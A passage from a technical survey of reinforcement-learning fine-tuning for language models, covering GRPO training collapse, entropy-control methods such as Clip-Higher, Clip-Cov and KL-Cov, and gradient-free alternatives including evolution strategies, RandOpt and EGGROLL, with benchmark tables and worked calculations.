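In a run with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Deng and colleagues found that reward rose at first while the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat. Between about steps 60 and 120, likelihood slowly declined while reward kept rising. After step 120, likelihood fell steeply, the gradient grew rapidly, and reward collapsed. The researchers describe this as a spiral, since lower likelihoods make the negative pushes stronger and those pushes lower the likelihoods further.

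They checked this by applying a single GRPO update to one question at a time and restoring the weights after each update. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions tested. Entropy rose slowly at first and then sharply before the collapse, while response length and the number of searches hardly changed. The first query eventually turned into random tokens.

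Their remedy adds a penalty when an action, such as a query or an answer, becomes less likely in a response with a non-negative advantage. The penalty applies only to the tokens responsible for the drop in likelihood. Without it, a run with the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed at around step 200. A very weak penalty delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a stronger one kept training stable past step 500. With the stronger penalty, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.480 on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 0.350 for the best GRPO checkpoint before collapse.

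This doesn't quite prove that displacement starts the collapse. A penalty on falling probabilities restrains updates in general, so it could also help if the collapse started with something else, such as training-inference mismatch. Deng and colleagues object that mismatch can't explain why PPO is more stable. Their objection is reasonable, since PPO can run on the same training and inference programs, but PPO also assigns advantages token by token and might tolerate mismatch better. A run with VeXact in the search setting would help separate the two explanations.

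The problem also affects GSPO, which uses a single ratio per response. On the 3-billion-parameter model, GSPO scored 0.331 without the penalty and 0.451 with it. In principle, any policy-gradient method with negative advantages and shared weights could displace correct responses. Giving the whole response one advantage makes this more likely, because good early steps get the same negative advantage as a bad ending.

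### Rising entropy and the claim of a common cause

Entropy and gradients can also rise sharply without search tools. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*EFRame*, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images, on the geometry problems of Geometry3K. Late in training, reward dropped sharply while entropy and gradient size spiked. They attribute this partly to equal-score groups, which leave fewer responses to learn from, making each update noisier. If 60% of the groups in a batch have equal scores, the noise-to-signal ratio rises by a factor of about 1.6, all else being equal.

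It makes sense that entropy and gradients rise together, because less likely tokens produce larger gradients. So as the model becomes less certain, the same advantages lead to much larger updates.

A spike isn't a reliable early warning, though. In the VeXact study's standard GRPO run, reward began falling well before the gradient spiked. The usual estimates of how far the policy had moved from its old version stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, even as performance declined. The run that used the sampler's own probabilities deteriorated without a comparably large jump in loss. Qi and colleagues suggest monitoring the mismatch, which grew before every collapse in their runs.

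*Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later argued that entropy collapse and training instability have the same root cause, which is that GRPO has no way to raise entropy when a hard problem calls for more exploration or to hold it down when training becomes noisy. Its method, UEC-RL, samples again at a higher temperature when every response to a prompt fails, and counters the resulting rise in entropy by training repeatedly on successful responses.

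On Geometry3K, the full method scored 55.4%, compared with 50.8% for GRPO. Removing the extra exploration lowered the score by 5.0 points, and removing the repeated training lowered it by 5.9. Either half alone did about as well as plain GRPO or slightly worse, which is good evidence that each half depends on the other but weaker evidence about why plain GRPO fails. Without the repeated training, the extra exploration still raised entropy, so the instability that followed may have come from the researchers' own method.

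A lack of entropy control can explain why nothing stopped a failure, but not what started it. VeXact is the clearest counterexample, because it prevented collapse by making two programs agree, without adding any entropy control. A single cause also fits poorly with such varied failures. Entropy falls in ordinary GRPO runs, including healthy ones, because likely tokens tend to earn rewards. Collapses have involved rounding errors and negative updates that spill over onto correct responses, and neither is a shortage of entropy regulation.

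These failures can still make one another worse. Low entropy can produce groups of answers with equal scores, these groups make the gradient noisier, and according to Zhang and colleagues, noisy updates increase the mismatch. Their learning-rate schedule also kept entropy higher than in the run that collapsed. A fix for one failure can therefore help with another, even when the two have different causes.

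## How well entropy can be controlled within gradient training

Developers can keep entropy from collapsing in several ways while still using GRPO. They can reward uncertainty directly, change how the objective clips updates, exempt a few tokens or whole responses from the update, or keep the model close to an earlier version. Most of these fixes raise entropy, and the better ones also add a few percentage points of accuracy. A fair test of evolutionary methods therefore has to compare them with GRPO that includes such a fix, as well as with plain GRPO.

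### The entropy bonus

The oldest repair adds entropy to the quantity that training maximises:

$$J(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal H(\theta)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much reward one extra nat of entropy is worth. A calculation for a single position shows why $\alpha$ is hard to choose. Suppose the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, and one of them earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The distribution that maximises reward plus the entropy bonus gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is its reward. With $\alpha$ = 0.05, the right token gets 99.97% of the probability. Doubling $\alpha$ to 0.1 reduces its share to 13%, and the rest goes to wrong tokens.

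The switch between the two happens at about $\alpha$ = 0.084, or at 0.0084 if picking the right token raises the chance of success by only 0.1 instead of 1. A long response contains positions of both kinds, so one coefficient can't suit them all. Real runs stop well before these end points, but the bonus pulls towards them at every step.

The entropy bonus has had mixed results in practice. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* that GRPO with the bonus scored below plain GRPO on five of six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and on three of six with Qwen2.5-7B. Verma tried two coefficients on a search agent with 4 billion parameters. The larger one made entropy explode until the model wrote noise, and the smaller one failed too. Verma concludes that no constant coefficient can work, because it stays fixed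 while the pressure towards collapse changes during training. Two settings are too few to establish that, and the tables in Verma's book are inconsistent about whether the smaller bonus led to a slower explosion or a return of the collapse.

An adjustable entropy bonus avoids part of the problem. Jin and colleagues switched one on only when entropy fell below its starting level, which let accuracy keep rising after the run without the bonus had stalled.

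### Moving the clip bounds

DAPO introduced Clip-Higher, which raises only the upper clip bound, from the usual 0.2 to 0.28. With a bound of 0.2, the objective rewards raising a token's probability from 0.01 to at most 0.012 on one batch. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The upper bound therefore mostly restrains rare tokens. Raising it makes little difference on one batch, but the difference compounds. After ten batches at the limit, the rare token would reach 0.062 under the old bound and 0.118 under the new one.

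*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proved, for a simplified model of training, that the upper clipping bound lowers entropy and the lower bound raises it. The upper bound discards updates that would further raise the probability of tokens that have already become more likely, and the lower bound discards updates that would further reduce the probability of tokens that have already become less likely. Both mostly affect rare tokens, whose probabilities change fastest in relative terms. Making a rare token more likely raises entropy and making it less likely lowers entropy, so blocking the increases reduces entropy and blocking the decreases preserves it. A developer who wants more entropy can loosen the upper bound or tighten the lower one.

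The proof relies on the same simplifications as the covariance theorem. It also assumes that a few tokens hold most of the probability, which is typical of pretrained language models but not of every distribution. Park and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping by considering random rewards, for which the rest of the update has no first-order effect on entropy. Their result helps explain why entropy fell with clipping in the earlier coin-flip experiment, where the upper clip must have lowered entropy more than the lower clip raised it. It doesn't explain why entropy rose once clipping was off.

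Clip-Higher has fairly good results. In the experiments by Chen, Shi and colleagues, it beat plain GRPO on all six benchmarks with both models, by an average of 2.2 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.1 on Qwen2.5-7B. In Verma's search agent, however, it only delayed the collapse. Clipping also has no effect in a run that makes only one update per batch, such as the GRPO baseline in *STARE*, so Clip-Higher can't help there.

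### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues designed Clip-Cov and KL-Cov to act on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance behind entropy loss. Both begin by giving every token $i$ in the batch a score:

$$c_i=(\ln p_i-\overline{\ln p})\,(A_i-\overline{A})$$

The bars mark averages over the batch. Clip-Cov then randomly samples a few of the tokens whose scores lie between two bounds and removes the sampled tokens from the gradient. Verma used bounds of 1 and 5 and sampled 0.02% of the batch's tokens. For 4,096 responses with 1,000 tokens each, that is about 820 of 4.1 million tokens. KL-Cov instead keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the gradient but penalizes moving their distributions away from those of the model that generated them.

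Clip-Cov can select an unlikely token in a wrong response while passing over a highly probable token in a correct one. This seems inconsistent with Verma's description of the method as capping updates that reinforce choices the model is already confident in. Suppose the average log-probability in the batch is −0.3. A token with probability 0.99 in a correct response with an advantage of +1.73 scores (−0.01 + 0.30) × 1.73 = 0.50, which is too low for Clip-Cov to select it. A token with probability 0.05 in a wrong response with an advantage of −0.58 scores (−3.00 + 0.30) × (−0.58) = 1.57, which is high enough to qualify.

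A log-probability can't exceed zero, so a confident token would need an advantage above 3.3 to reach Clip-Cov's lower bound, but the maximum in a group of eight is 2.65. With these settings, Clip-Cov mainly stops training from further lowering the probability of rare tokens in wrong responses, much like a tighter lower clip bound. This fits measurements in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, where the top 1% of tokens in a 7-billion-parameter GRPO model accounted for 92% of the positive covariance in wrong responses but only 10% in correct ones.

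verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page by the methods' designers in the documentation of the verl training library, gives results on seven mathematics benchmarks. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 | 45.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 | 50.6 |
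| KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 | 51.6 |

(The averages here are simple means of the seven scores. The page's own averages differ from these by up to 1.3 points across the two model sizes.)

KL-Cov's 15-point lead over GRPO on AIME 2024 amounts to four and a half of the 30 problems. Clip-Higher gained nearly as much there but lost seven points on MATH500. Clip-Cov scored lower than GRPO on AMC (67.2 against 69.7), so the page isn't quite right to report improvements from both Clip-Cov and KL-Cov on all benchmarks.

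Three later studies have tested one or both methods against GRPO: *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, *GRPODropout* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026), and the study by Chen, Shi and colleagues. The next table gives the change in average score relative to GRPO, in percentage points. Each study used its own benchmarks, so only the comparisons within a row are exact.

| Study | Model | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
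| verl | Qwen2.5-7B | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| verl | Qwen2.5-32B | +5.5 | +6.4 |
| *Not All Entropy Is Equal* | Qwen2.5-3B | +3.3 | −1.1 |
| *Not All Entropy Is Equal* | Qwen2.5-7B | collapsed | +4.0 |
| Chen, Shi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +1.7 | not tested |
| Chen, Shi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.7 | not tested |
| Deng, Yan and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | −9.1 | +0.2 |
| Deng, Yan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | +2.9 | +3.1 |
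| Deng, Yan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | +0.7 | +1.0 |

KL-Cov outperformed GRPO in six of seven comparisons, though often only slightly. Clip-Cov is less dependable. Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.0% after training with it, down from 50.2% before training. Clip-Cov can also hurt performance outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, Chen, Shi and colleagues measured 27.4% for Clip-Cov and 37.2% for GRPO, although Clip-Cov was four points better at programming.

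### Long training with a moving reference model

A KL penalty slows the loss of entropy indirectly, by pulling the model towards a reference model whose outputs are more varied. Many developers have dropped it, but NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept it for a training run of about 16,000 GPU-hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The report argues that dropping the penalty makes sense for base models, which must change a lot, but that this model could already reason at length before the run.

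As training moves the model further from the reference, the penalty increasingly dominates the objective and useful updates shrink. NVIDIA's solution is a reset, which clears the optimiser's record of past gradients and replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model, so the penalty starts again from zero.

The recipe combined resets with several other measures. It used clip bounds of 0.2 below and 0.4 above, a sampling temperature of 1.2 and a KL coefficient of only 0.0001, and it discarded groups with equal scores. Training went through a series of stages:

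- In the first stage, validation scores rose and then deteriorated. After a reset with otherwise identical settings, they improved again.
- The third stage added instruction-following data and ended when the model began repeating answers without stopping. The next two penalised responses that didn't end properly.
- Later stages doubled the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 32, with two more resets, then returned to 16 and doubled the maximum length to about 16,000 tokens.

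The final model gained 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles over its starting point. In smaller ablations of some components, using separate clip bounds and discarding equal-score groups raised AIME 2024 scores by up to five points. A higher sampling temperature raised entropy at the start but only delayed the collapse. According to the report, the KL penalty was a stronger and more stable remedy than temperature or DAPO's changes.

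The best evidence for resets is the recovery after the first stage, because nothing else changed at that point. But the reset changed both the reference and the optimiser, so either could have caused the recovery. Later stages also changed the data, the rewards or the number of responses, so it is hard to say how much the resets contributed to the final scores. A reset also does not set a lower limit on entropy, because if the model has already become less varied, the new reference is less varied too.

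### Dropping responses and scheduling entropy

GRPODropout keeps the objective unchanged but changes which responses the model learns from. It estimates how much each response in a group would lower entropy, using the response's advantage and average log-probability per token. It then marks responses for removal, starting with those that would lower entropy most, until the remaining responses are no longer estimated to lower it overall. It keeps any marked response that doesn't have a positive advantage and removes the rest. Training therefore skips some correct answers that the model was already likely to give.

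Removing correct responses unbalances the group's advantages. If four of eight responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Without one of the correct responses, the advantages sum to −1, so the update overall lowers the probability of what the model wrote and shifts it to text the model didn't sample, whether good or bad. GRPODropout therefore subtracts a weighted average of the remaining advantages, in which likelier responses count more. With equal weights, the three correct responses would each get +1.14 and the four wrong ones −0.86 each, for a total of zero.

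Deng, Yan and colleagues found that with Qwen3-4B, the method used an average of 7.03 of every eight responses, yet ended with more than five times GRPO's entropy on the training problems. Its accuracy, averaged over three model sizes, was 1.55 points above GRPO's but only 0.11 above KL-Cov's, and KL-Cov did slightly better on the two larger models. Without rebalancing, Qwen3-1.7B kept nearly twice the entropy of the full method, but its average accuracy was 28.8% instead of 55.0%. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy also fell, to 16.0%, and its entropy collapsed.

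Chen, Shi and colleagues aim for different levels of entropy at different stages of training. Their clip bounds depend on each token's current probability. Making the upper bound looser for rare tokens and tighter for common ones raises entropy. Doing the same with the lower bound reduces entropy, because training can then lower the probabilities of rare tokens further.

One schedule raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second. Another lets entropy fall, then raises it, then lowers it again. A third switches to the bounds that raise entropy when it drops to 20% of its starting value, and switches back when it rises above a ceiling that declines over the run. If entropy starts at 0.5 nats, the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling halfway through training is 0.3.

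On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first schedule averaged 56.1% over six benchmarks, compared with 53.6% for Clip-Higher and 51.4% for GRPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, the thermostat did best at 48.4%, compared with 47.8% for Clip-Higher and 47.4% for the first schedule. The best schedule depends on the model, so a developer who has to choose one in advance can't count on the larger gains.

### Breakdowns and stalled runs

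The worst failure of an entropy-control method is the collapsed run in the table above. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Qwen2.5-7B trained with Clip-Cov still answered 60.8% of MATH500 problems correctly at step 3,600. Only 400 steps later it managed 0.2%, and its accuracy remained close to zero after that. (The paper's results table gives 72.8% for the step-3,600 model.) Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%.

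Clip-Cov had no way to reverse the breakdown. Groups in which every response fails provide no gradient, and most updates during the breakdown had neither a reward signal nor any tokens for Clip-Cov to remove. This explains why the run didn't recover but not why it started to fail. The other five methods avoided a breakdown at the same size, but the study ran each method only once at each size, so it can't show whether Clip-Cov caused the breakdown or it happened by chance.

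Verma had more success controlling entropy with Clip-Cov. When it was combined with Clip-Higher, the search agent's entropy fell slowly from 0.73 to about 0.64 by step 750, whereas in the first version it had fallen from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. It is less certain how much this helped accuracy, because the agent's score of 66.7% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA came from about 36 questions, and two later evaluations with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%.

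Other runs in the book kept their entropy without learning much. In a comparison run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up but accuracy zigzagged. A 14-billion-parameter model trained to fix software bugs at first lost nearly all its entropy within 30 steps and wrote responses of about four tokens. After five rounds of changes, including Clip-Cov, a KL penalty and a falling learning rate, it trained stably to step 146, with entropy still at about 0.30. But its average reward had barely moved, and only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. The model solved too few bugs to learn from its successes, and the partial credit Verma added rewarded activity, such as running commands, more than repairs.

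### What entropy control leaves unfixed

Higher entropy doesn't reliably increase coverage, even among repaired versions of GRPO. Deng, Yan and colleagues measured both in Qwen3-4B on four sets of competition problems.

| Method | Entropy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.045 | 63.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.090 | 76.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.151 | 72.7% |
| DAPO | 0.180 | 69.4% |
| GRPODropout | 0.229 | 75.2% |

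All four repairs improved coverage by more than five points over plain GRPO. Clip-Cov solved the most problems with half of DAPO's entropy, so a developer can't choose among the repairs by how much entropy they preserve. The table doesn't show whether any of them matched the untrained model's coverage. Verma made that comparison for a 14-billion-parameter model that Clip-Cov had kept at an entropy of about 0.4 to 0.5. Its pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, but with 64 attempts it solved 19 of 30 problems, one fewer than before training. That difference could easily be chance, but the result shows no sign of new abilities.

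Entropy control also can't supply a reward when every attempt fails, and breakdowns caused by training-inference mismatch need separate corrections. But it does provide a better baseline than plain GRPO for judging evolutionary methods. KL-Cov has the steadiest record of the methods here, and Clip-Higher is the easiest to add to a run that makes several updates per batch. An evolutionary method that beats only plain GRPO might improve on it no more than either of these would.

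## What it means to avoid gradients, and how evolution strategies work

Researchers use "gradient-free" for three quite different ways of improving a language model's answers: evolution strategies (ES), selection of noisy copies, and trajectory search. Selection methods score noisy copies of the model, as ES does, but keep only the best ones, without averaging.

| Method | What varies | What the scores decide | Weights afterwards |
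|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | the weights | how much each noise sample counts in an average | slightly moved |
| Selection of noisy copies | the weights | which copies to keep | those of the chosen copies |
| Trajectory search | the text | which texts to keep and revise | unchanged |

None of the three needs backpropagation, but ES still estimates a gradient from the scores and follows it to change the model's weights. So it may still have failures that come from changing shared weights to raise a reward, although it avoids training-inference mismatch.

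### How noisy copies yield a gradient

Accuracy on a fixed set of problems is a poor target for ordinary calculus. If a model always writes its most likely token, a tiny change to its weights usually leaves every answer as it was, and occasionally flips one. Accuracy is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. ES works instead with the average reward over random changes to the weights:

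$$J_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\epsilon$ holds one independent standard normal number for each weight, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. This average is smooth even where $R$ jumps. Suppose a model answers correctly only when a certain weight is above 1, and the weight is now 0.9. Accuracy and its slope are both zero. But with $\sigma$ = 0.1, about 16% of noisy copies have the weight above 1, so the smoothed accuracy is 0.16 and its slope is 2.4. If the weight were 0.5, only about one copy in 3.5 million would succeed. In practice, ES would have nothing to learn from, just as GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response fails.

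The gradient of the smoothed reward is

$$\nabla J_\sigma(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]$$

so averaging the noise samples, each multiplied by its copy's reward, gives an estimate of it. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, derive this formula in the same way as the policy gradient. Both multiply a reward by the gradient of the log-probability of a random choice. In GRPO the random choice is a token, whose probability depends on the weights through the whole network, so the software has to backpropagate. In ES the random choice is the Gaussian noise, and the gradient of its log-probability is simply $\epsilon/\sigma$, which the software already knows because it drew the noise.

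### The algorithm for language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, first released in September 2025, applied ES to all the weights of models with up to 14 billion parameters. One update has four steps:

1. Draw 30 random seeds, each of which determines a complete set of noise.
2. For each seed, add the noise to the weights, run the model on the training problems, record its average reward and subtract the noise again.
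3. Convert the 30 rewards to z-scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. Regenerate the noise from each seed and add it to the weights in proportion to its z-score.

In symbols, with $Z_i$ for the z-score of copy $i$ and $N$ for the population size, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Qiu and colleagues used $N$ = 30, $\sigma$ = 0.001 and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.0005, which absorbs the factor $1/\sigma$.

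Storing seeds instead of the noise itself saves a lot of memory. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, one set of noise takes 14 gigabytes and 30 sets take 420 gigabytes. A seed takes a few bytes, and machines working in parallel need to exchange only seeds and rewards. The software also adds and removes noise one layer at a time, so beyond the model itself it needs memory for only one layer's noise.

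Every copy uses greedy decoding, which means it always picks its most likely token. Differences in reward therefore come only from the weights, not from random sampling. The reward also depends only on which token is most likely at each position, not on how much more likely it is than the others. This means the reward doesn't directly favour certainty, although a larger gap in probability does make an answer more robust to noise.

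The z-scores resemble GRPO's advantages, but they compare whole models instead of responses to one prompt. Each copy gets a single score for all its answers, and ES doesn't work out which response or token contributed to it. Qiu and colleagues deliberately left out several common refinements, including the Adam optimiser and mirrored noise, which tests each noise sample with both signs.

A population of 30 is surprisingly small. Qiu and colleagues contrast it with populations of 10,000 or more in earlier work on networks with at most a few million weights, though Sarkar and colleagues put the maximum in the best-known of those studies at 1,440. Each member of the population answers many problems, so an update can take far more than 30 responses. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, ran the same algorithm with 800 problems per update, which comes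 to 24,000 responses, or 12 million over 500 updates. One round in Cui and colleagues' survey of GRPO-style training sampled 4,096 responses.

### One update worked through

Suppose a model has only two weights, 2.00 and −1.00, and an accuracy of 60%. Let $\sigma$ = 0.1 and $\alpha$ = 0.05. Near these weights, accuracy rises with the first weight and falls with the second, and it also falls with distance in any direction. If $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the noise on the two weights, then

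$$R=0.60+0.04\,\epsilon_1-0.02\,\epsilon_2-0.05\,(\epsilon_1^2+\epsilon_2^2)$$

The algorithm doesn't know this formula. It sees only the rewards of four noisy copies:

| Noise | Copy's weights | Reward | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 2.1, −0.9 | 0.52 | +0.447 |
| (+1, −1) | 2.1, −1.1 | 0.56 | +1.342 |
| (−1, +1) | 1.9, −0.9 | 0.44 | −1.342 |
| (−1, −1) | 1.9, −1.1 | 0.48 | −0.447 |

The mean reward is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.0447. Multiplying each noise sample by its z-score and averaging gives

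$$\frac{0.447+1.342+1.342+0.447}{4}=0.894$$

for the first weight and, by the same calculation, −0.447 for the second. After multiplying by 0.05, the new weights are 2.045 and −1.022, and accuracy is 61%.

All four copies were worse than the original model, yet their average improved it. Each copy lost ten points because it was far from the starting weights. Subtracting the mean score removes that shared loss and leaves the differences due to direction. The update moves the weights much less than the noise did, so it loses only 1.25 points to distance, while gaining 2.24 from the slope. Switching to the best copy would have cut accuracy to 56%.

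These four noise samples balance perfectly, so the update points exactly along the gradient. With four random samples, the update would usually point at some angle to the gradient, and with billions of weights that angle is close to 90 degrees.

### Why thirty copies can be enough

Thirty noise samples cover only 30 directions out of billions, so the update can't point anywhere near the true gradient. Dailey and colleagues split it into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. If the reward is locally a straight slope and the scores are exact, the part along the gradient has an average length of $\alpha$, however many copies there are. The rest has a length of about

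$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. For 7 billion weights and 30 copies, that is roughly $15{,}000\,\alpha$. The model moves 15,000 units in useless directions for every unit of progress.

This can still work if the useless movement does little harm. With curvature included, the expected change in reward is approximately

$$\alpha\,c\,\|g\|-\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}(Q)$$

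where $\|g\|$ is the steepness of the reward, $c$ is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the scores reflect the gradient, and $\mathrm{tr}(Q)$ is the total downward curvature over all directions. Only the second term depends on the population size. Suppose it cancels a tenth of the gain with 30 copies. With three copies it would cancel all of it, while 300 copies would raise the net gain only from 90% of the maximum to 99%. The number of weights matters only through the total curvature, which can stay small if most directions are nearly flat.

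The same formula explains how a model can improve while all its copies get worse. At the settings Qiu and colleagues used, an update is about an eleventh as long as the noise in a single copy. Loss from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the update's loss from curvature is about 1/120 of a copy's.

Dailey and colleagues observed this in real training, with two 7-billion-parameter language models on number puzzles and a small image classifier. Early on, many copies beat the current model. Later almost none did, but the model kept improving. Four further experiments, on the puzzle runs, support their explanation:

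- In a Sudoku run with Qwen2.5-7B, they computed 30 separate updates at each population size. The average gain rose with population size and levelled off at around 30, while the updates kept getting shorter.
- They tested 300 noise directions at several scales. Directions that did relatively well with large noise also tended to do relatively well with small noise.
- Training with a tenth or a quarter of the usual noise produced more copies that beat the current model but slower progress. Accuracy also jitters at very fine scales, and this jitter hides the small differences between such copies.
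- Moving a short distance towards the best of 30 copies did improve the model, but clearly less than averaging all 30.

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found that their 4-billion-parameter model moved a distance of 87.28 in 100 updates, compared with about 87 for a pure random walk. This confirms that the updates are almost entirely noise. It doesn't explain why the noise is harmless, because z-scored updates have nearly the same length whatever the reward is.

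The reason for the low total curvature is less certain. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a small number of combined parameters can be as effective as adjusting all the weights. Qiu and colleagues later suggested that this might be why small populations work, but left the question open. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) then proposed that only a few directions are sharply curved and that their number doesn't grow in proportion to model size.

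Their evidence is indirect because they didn't measure the curvature itself. They added noise to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that small populations contained improved copies at every size, on three tasks. But ES evidently doesn't need improved copies. Their hypothesis is still compatible with the results of Dailey and colleagues, by whose formula copies can average three standard deviations below the current model if the curvature is spread over as few as 18 directions.

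There is good evidence that averaging preserves the signal and shrinks the harmful part of the noise, though it comes mostly from one 7-billion-parameter model on two puzzles. The flatness that would make averaging sufficient is still a hypothesis. People who helped develop the method co-wrote both explanations. The number of copies needed is also not always 30. In the formula, doubling the step size doubles the number needed to keep the same share of the gain.

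### RandOpt: selection without averaging

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) describe RandOpt. They make 5,000 noisy copies of a model, score each once on a small training set and keep the best 50. All 50 copies answer each new question, and RandOpt uses the most common answer. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) explain that ES combines all the scores into one step, while RandOpt keeps the top copies as models.

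This requires some copies to be better than the original. Gan and Isola found that such copies are common around large pretrained models, even though the space has billions of dimensions. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of copies that beat the original by a given margin rose steadily with model size. Noise that helped on one task often hurt on another. In a toy experiment with a small network that continues curves, useful copies appeared after pretraining on many kinds of curve, but not without pretraining. A network pretrained only on the type of curve used in the test had almost no room to improve.

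RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES with the same training compute. However, in part of this comparison the PPO and GRPO models answered each question once, while RandOpt had 50 votes. Gan and Isola acknowledge this and note that some of the gain comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. They present RandOpt mainly as evidence that post-training is easy once a model is well pretrained.

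Voting accounts for much of the result. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, RandOpt scored 59.7% on MATH-500 with 50 copies voting but 48.5% with only the best copy. On GSM8K, it scored 76.4% and 67.9%. In Cendra and colleagues' own runs on MATH-500, the best of 1,000 copies scored 39.8%, slightly below the original model's 41.0%, while a vote among the best 20 scored 53.6%. They don't report a vote among repeated answers from the original model, so it isn't clear how much the noise contributed.

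Picking the copy with the highest score also rewards luck. Cendra and colleagues scored 200 copies on 200 GSM8K problems, then tested every copy on new problems. The copies came from a guided search, which uses earlier scores to choose the next candidate, but random guessing has the same problem. Among the best copies, scores on the original problems ranged from about 80% to 88%, while accuracy on the new problems stayed at about 68%. ES is less prone to this because no single copy's score decides the outcome.

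RandOpt's search doesn't update a model step by step, so with enough machines it could run in a single round. With 200 selection problems, the search requires a million responses, and answering each question afterwards requires 50 more. Gan and Isola show that training one model to imitate the voters can reduce the number needed per question.

### EGGROLL's low-rank noise

Ordinary ES runs slowly with large populations because each copy has its own version of every weight matrix. The chip then spends most of its time moving numbers from memory instead of doing arithmetic. EGGROLL, the method Sarkar and colleagues introduced, uses noise with a simpler structure. For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the noise is

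$$E=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}AB^{\top}$$

where $A$ is an $m\times r$ matrix of random numbers, $B$ is $n\times r$, and the rank $r$ can be as low as 1. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 normally needs 16.8 million noise numbers per copy. At rank 1 it needs 8,192.

The network never has to build the noisy matrix. To process an input $x$, it computes

$$(W+\sigma E)x=Wx+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r}A(B^{\top}x)$$

All copies use the same stored $W$, and each adds its own small correction. For models with billions of parameters and large populations, this made training over a hundred times faster, reaching 91% of the speed of generating text in batches. Every response can come from a different copy, whereas Qiu and colleagues' method needs each copy to answer many problems to use the hardware efficiently.

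Each copy's noise has low rank, but the update can have a higher rank because it averages over many copies. An average of 30 rank-1 samples has a rank of up to 30, and an average of 4,096 can reach full rank. Sarkar and colleagues used up to 1,048,576 copies to train a small language model from scratch using only integers, which backpropagation handles badly. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a Transformer trained with backpropagation. The two models had different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

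Low-rank noise does introduce an error. The rule of multiplying the reward by $\epsilon/\sigma$ is correct for Gaussian noise, but a product of two Gaussian matrices isn't Gaussian. Sarkar and colleagues proved that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/r$. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, worked out in September 2026 what happens at rank 1 and other low ranks. They break the reward down into waves across weight space and show that the average update shrinks the contribution of fast waves. A direction in which a wave has frequency $s$ is multiplied by

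$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2s^2/r}$$

At rank 1, the factor is 0.99 when $\sigma s$ = 0.1 but 0.5 when $\sigma s$ = 1. The update shrinks by different amounts in different directions, so its overall direction can also change. The error disappears at every rank if the reward is quadratic, but Kaya and Hashemi constructed a reward on a 2-by-2 matrix for which EGGROLL's average update pushes the weights away from a maximum. Their example is artificial, so it proves that this failure is possible but not that it happens in language models.

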